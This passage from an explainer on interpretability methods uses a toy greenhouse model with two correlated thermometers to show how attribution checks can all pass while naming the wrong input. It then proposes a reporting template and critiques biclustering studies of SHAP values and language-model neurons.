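Other purposes require a more complete explanation. Suppose a developer wants to stop a language model from revealing private addresses, and disables a circuit that produces them. If a backup circuit can also produce them, the model may reveal addresses again on prompts that the developer did not test. An explanation that reproduced the behaviour perfectly would not have been enough, because the developer needed to know every way the model could produce the addresses.

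People who want to understand a model may also be dissatisfied with several incompatible explanations. Méloux and colleagues consider using stricter criteria, and using several complementary criteria at once. For example, a researcher could require that a circuit reproduce the behaviour on its own, that disabling it remove the behaviour, and that disabling it leave other tasks unharmed. Each requirement would rule out some candidates, but more than one might remain.

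An explanation also has to be tested on cases that weren't used to choose it. Zeroing Yavuz's 12 neurons for capital questions lowered the model's preference for the right answer by 24% on ten new questions. The neurons pass the test for that purpose, but they would be no use for changing which city the model gives as the capital of France.

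## A complete check, worked on a small model

An explanation can pass most of these checks and still be wrong. The invented example below builds on the earlier one about two thermometers that always agree, and it is small enough that we can apply each check by hand.

A greenhouse has two thermometers side by side. A model receives their readings, x₁ and x₂, as differences from the target temperature, and outputs a signal for the cooling system:

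s(x) = x₁

The model does not use x₂. The available data consist of five cases in which x₁ and x₂ are equal, with readings of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2.

Ordinary training could produce this model. Suppose the correct signal equals the shared reading, and we train a linear model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ by adjusting its weights in small steps that reduce the error. Because the inputs are equal, every step changes both weights by the same amount, until the weights add up to 1. Starting weights of 0.4 and −0.6 end at 1 and 0, which is the model above. Swapping the starting weights produces a model that uses only x₂, with final weights of 0 and 1.

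Explanation A is (1, 0), which is right, and explanation B is (0, 1). Both come from a method that uses only the recorded inputs and outputs. The method finds the input that best predicts the output, assigns that input the slope of the best-fitting line, and assigns the other input 0. If both inputs predict the output equally well, the method picks the first input for A and the second for B, so A is right by luck.

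### What each check returns

| Check | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| Infidelity when both inputs move by d | 0 | 0 |
| Average slope after shuffling the outputs | 0 | 0 |
| Result on resampled cases | Always (1, 0) | Always (0, 1) |
| Another method with the same tie rule | Agrees | Agrees |
| Squared error when only x₂ moves by d | 0 | d² |

If both readings fall by d, the output falls by d, as both explanations predict. Every pair of attributions that adds up to 1 has the same perfect infidelity, including (0.5, 0.5) and (3, −2). Sarpong and Commey give a formula, from Yeh and colleagues, for the attributions with the lowest infidelity:

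φ* = E[IIᵀ]⁻¹ E[I(s(x) − s(x − I))]

When I is always (d, d), all four entries of the matrix IIᵀ are d². This matrix has no inverse, so the formula can't give a unique answer. If half of the changes move only x₁ and the other half only x₂, the matrix has an inverse and the formula gives (1, 0). AXE can't distinguish A from B either, because it uses only real cases.

There are 120 ways to order the five outputs, and only the original order gives a slope of 1, so both explanations have a p-value of 1/120, or about 0.008. This correctly shows that the output is related to the readings, but not which reading the model uses. Randomising the model's weights does not reveal B's error either. With weights of 0.3 and −0.8, for example, the outputs are −0.5 times the shared reading, and B's method returns (0, −0.5), so the explanation changes with the weights, as the sanity check requires.

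B's method also returns (0, 1) on any resample that contains at least two different readings. It would return the same explanation for the retrained model that uses only x₂, and that explanation would be correct. Stability across the two models is a fault here because they work differently.

An easy way to discover the problem is to swap the columns and run the method again. It now selects the other thermometer. This shows that the method can't distinguish between the inputs, but not which explanation is right.

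Agreement with another method adds little evidence here. If someone trains a small decision tree to imitate the model, splitting the cases by x₁ or by x₂ reduces the error equally, so software that keeps the last of several equally good splits will choose x₂ too. Arbitrary details can also affect real methods. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* presents two decision trees that compute the same function but get different feature rankings from one version of TreeSHAP, a fast way to calculate Shapley values for trees.

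Test models with known answers can reveal the tie rule. If a researcher builds one model that outputs x₁ and another that outputs x₂, B's method returns (0, 1) for both and is wrong about the first. The test catches this error only if the two readings are equal in the artificial data. If the readings were independent, there would be no tie and the method would pass.

Finally, the researcher can lower x₂ by d and leave x₁ alone. The output stays the same, as A predicts, while B predicts a fall of d. This rules out B but doesn't fully confirm A, because (5, 0) also has an error of 0. Changing only x₁ by d gives A an error of 0 and (5, 0) an error of 16d².

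Permutation importance also changes one input at a time, shuffling its values and measuring the loss of accuracy, so it would correctly give x₂ no importance. That result would apply only to this trained copy of the model. Barros de Andrade e Sousa (2025) warns that the method's rankings are often unreliable when features are correlated. One possible reason is that retraining could produce a copy that uses x₂ instead, which would reverse the ranking.

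### Does the difference matter?

While both thermometers work, they always agree, so either explanation is enough to predict every real output. But if the greenhouse became too cold because x₁ was reading ten degrees too high, an engineer who trusted B would replace the wrong thermometer.

The difference can matter even if the inputs never separate. Shanklin and colleagues quote the official interpretation of the US credit rules, under which a lender's stated reasons must relate "only to those factors actually scored". If x₁ and x₂ were two facts about loan applicants, a notice based on B would name a factor that the model had not scored.

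As in the example from Rawal and colleagues, testing only a small change can also miss an effect. Another model could match this one on all the available data but output the average of the readings whenever they differ by five degrees or more. In that model, only a large change in x₂ would affect the output.

### Two genes with the same profile

Suppose gene G controls how much pigment a cell makes, and gene H always rises and falls with G. A bicluster that contains both genes correctly shows that they vary together, but it would be wrong to conclude from H's profile that H makes the pigment.

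If genes G and H have identical rows in the matrix, replacing G with H in a bicluster leaves its residue, significance and stability unchanged. Gene annotations could distinguish them if earlier experiments had established what each gene does. Otherwise, a biologist has to disable one gene at a time. If cells without H still make the normal amount of pigment, they don't need H for it.

A positive result is harder to interpret in the greenhouse than in the model. If H controls G, disabling H also lowers G's activity, and the pigment disappears even if H isn't directly involved in making it. To check whether it is, the biologist would have to restore G's activity by other means. In the model, it is easy to hold x₁ fixed while changing x₂.

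The model's exact outputs are another advantage. If the thermometers differed by a tenth of a degree in just one case, x₁ would still predict every output perfectly but x₂ would not, so they would not be tied. In an expression matrix, measurement noise could easily hide such a small difference.

### Which check to do first

In biology, leaving the experiment until last makes sense because calculations on an existing matrix take much less work. Interventions on a neural network usually take little work too, so the greenhouse example suggests a different order for checking explanations, which is stating the claim, looking for inputs that vary together, and changing them separately before resampling or trying further methods. This order is an inference from the example, not an established standard. It is less practical for the internal components of a large language model, which have too many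 combinations to test, but the other checks can help to decide which of those components to change.

In *Evaluating Explainability*, Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025) at the US Food and Drug Administration recommend that checks of explanations for medical devices start with consistency, meaning that similar inputs get similar explanations. In their tests on artificial mammograms, changing the radiation dose or rotating the image could noticeably change the heatmaps meant to explain a lesion detector, although the detector's accuracy remained stable. A doctor would have good reason to distrust such heatmaps. But B would pass a consistency test perfectly, so starting there would not have saved any work.

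### A reporting template

Several checklists already exist. Under Sarpong and Commey's, a report describes the model, the method and its assumptions, then gives the results of at least one randomisation test, one faithfulness score and one stability score. B could pass all three. The last item, on known failure modes, would at least give a warning. In their example of a credit-risk report, this item lists a correlation of 0.71 between income and the debt-to-income ratio.

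The "explainability card" by Lago and colleagues describes an explanation method, its intended users and its known failures, and reports its consistency, plausibility, fidelity and usefulness. Plausibility is how well an explanation matches a human one. Lago and colleagues knew exactly where each lesion was in the mammograms, and one method's heatmaps overlapped the lesions more than the other's. But a lesion's position is a fact about the image, and the detector might have relied on something else. An engineer who expected the greenhouse model to use x₂ would likewise find B more plausible than A.

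*Transparent AI* (2025) adds the useful advice to report negative results as well as positive ones, and individual cases as well as averages.

The template below draws on these proposals and on the greenhouse example. It applies to attributions, sparse-autoencoder features and circuits.

| What to report | What a failure indicates | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The claim, stated so that some result would contradict it | The other checks have nothing definite to test | Whether the claim is true |
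| At least two scores, with the assumptions of each | The explanation does not fit, or the score suits a different claim | Other explanations may score equally well |
| The null model, and what it keeps from the real data or network | Chance or an untrained network can produce the same result | The explanation may credit the wrong part with a real effect |
| What was resampled or retrained, and what stayed fixed | The method is noisy, several answers are nearly tied, or the retrained models differ | The method may make the same mistake every time |
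| The methods compared, and the assumptions, data and tie rules they share | At least one is wrong, or they measure different things | A shared assumption may explain the agreement |
| The interventions: which parts changed, together or separately, and by how much | The model does not respond as the explanation predicts | Other parts, combinations or sizes of change may give a different result |

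The meaning of the other entries depends on the first. The greenhouse model's output rises with x₂ in the available data, and the first four checks in the earlier table support that claim. But changing x₂ alone does not change the output, and only the last check tests for this.

A report that gave only "infidelity 0, p = 0.008, perfectly stable, confirmed by another method" would look excellent. If it also gave the details about shared assumptions and separate changes, a reader could find the problem with B without repeating the work.

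### Biclustering the attributions

Pensa, Crombach and colleagues (2025) applied biclustering to explanations in *Combining SHAP-driven Co-clustering and Shallow Decision Trees to Explain XGBoost*. They started from a table with a row for each case, a column for each feature and the size of the feature's SHAP value in each cell. They used co-clustering, a form of biclustering that puts every row and every column into exactly one group, and then trained a small decision tree on the most important features for each group of cases. XGBoost combines many decision trees and is not a neural network, but the same approach could work for a network's attributions.

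They measured how often the small trees gave the same answer as XGBoost on cases held back from training. Their method had the highest or joint highest agreement on 11 of 20 data sets, against 8 and 5 for two competing methods, although its advantage was statistically significant over only one of them. This is sound evidence that the trees predict XGBoost's answers, but weaker evidence about which features XGBoost uses, since a tree based on x₂ would agree with the greenhouse model every time.

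Calculating SHAP values first gives some protection. A feature that XGBoost never uses has a SHAP value of 0, and the method excludes it from the small trees. But the method also drops any feature whose importance is below the average for its block. If age and mileage formed one block, with importances of 0.2 and 0.6, the average would be 0.4 and the method would leave out age. Pensa and colleagues suggest that a car insurer could search such trees for signs of discrimination. The omission is serious for that purpose, because XGBoost could be using age even though age appears in none of the trees.

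The co-clustering depends on its random starting point, so they ran it 30 times and kept the result that scored best on the method's own index. Reporting how closely the 30 results agreed would have measured part of its stability with almost no extra work.

Clustering attributions can recover groups that were built into simulated data. *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (2026) used data with known subgroups, and ordinary clustering of a neural network's SHAP values separated cases by the signs of the two features that defined those subgroups.

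### Biclustering a language model's neurons

*Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017), an early example of biclustering a network's internal responses, grouped hidden units with the words they responded to, mainly to give people an overview. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) did something similar with all the layers of three Qwen2.5 models in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*. Their matrix has a row for each neuron and a column for each text, and each entry is the neuron's average activation strength on that text. They divided the matrix into K "function modules", each a group of neurons paired with a group of texts.

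Their search maximises

L(F) = ξ(F) · B(F)

where ξ is the average activation inside the modules and B is the harmonic mean of the module sizes (neurons multiplied by texts). B is there to prevent one huge module and many tiny ones.

It also strongly biases the index toward modules of equal size. For example, an invented matrix of ten neurons and ten texts has two perfect blocks of ones, one 8 × 8 and one 2 × 2, and zeros elsewhere. The correct division has ξ = 1 and B = 7.5, so L = 7.5. Cutting the matrix into two 5 × 5 modules splits the large block and lowers ξ to 0.76, but it raises B to 25 and L to 19, more than twice the score of the correct division.

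On the largest model, with seven billion weights and K = 10, the method of Yu and colleagues scored 25.2 on L, and the best of five other clustering methods scored 16.9. This shows that the search works, but the other methods were not designed to maximise L.

Their other score is more independent because it uses text categories, such as mathematics or translation, that played no part in the search. They trained a classifier to predict a text's category from the average activation of each module. With ten modules, the classifier was right on 75.4% of new texts, compared with 73.4% for the best competing method. With 20 modules, all six methods scored between 77% and 82%, so almost any set of 20 averages may give much of this accuracy.

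Dividing the neurons into 20 random groups would show how much. The main experiments do not include this comparison or one with shuffled activations. Such a null model is especially important here because the method must put every neuron and text into a module, so it would return modules even from noise.

Similar wording in the prompts could also produce modules. A "mathematics" module might consist of neurons that respond to digits and equals signs. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a useful control. It grouped 46 tasks by the neurons they shared, then tried to obtain the same four groups using four measures of prompt similarity alone. It concludes that similar prompts do not explain the groups.

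Yu and colleagues found modules for programming, mathematics and writing whether they set the number of modules to 10, 15 or 20, which is some evidence of stability. Repeating the search on new texts with a different mixture of categories would be a harder test. The competing methods all used the same activations, so agreement between them could not show that activation is the right thing to measure.

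The main weakness is the assumption that a strongly activated neuron has a significant effect on how the model processes a text. In the greenhouse, x₂ is always exactly as strong as x₁ but has no effect. The results of Yu and colleagues support the claim that certain neurons are unusually active on certain kinds of text. To support the stronger claim that a module carries out mathematics, they could replace its neurons' activations with average values, do the same to random groups of equally active neurons, and compare how much each replacement worsens the model's mathematics and writing.
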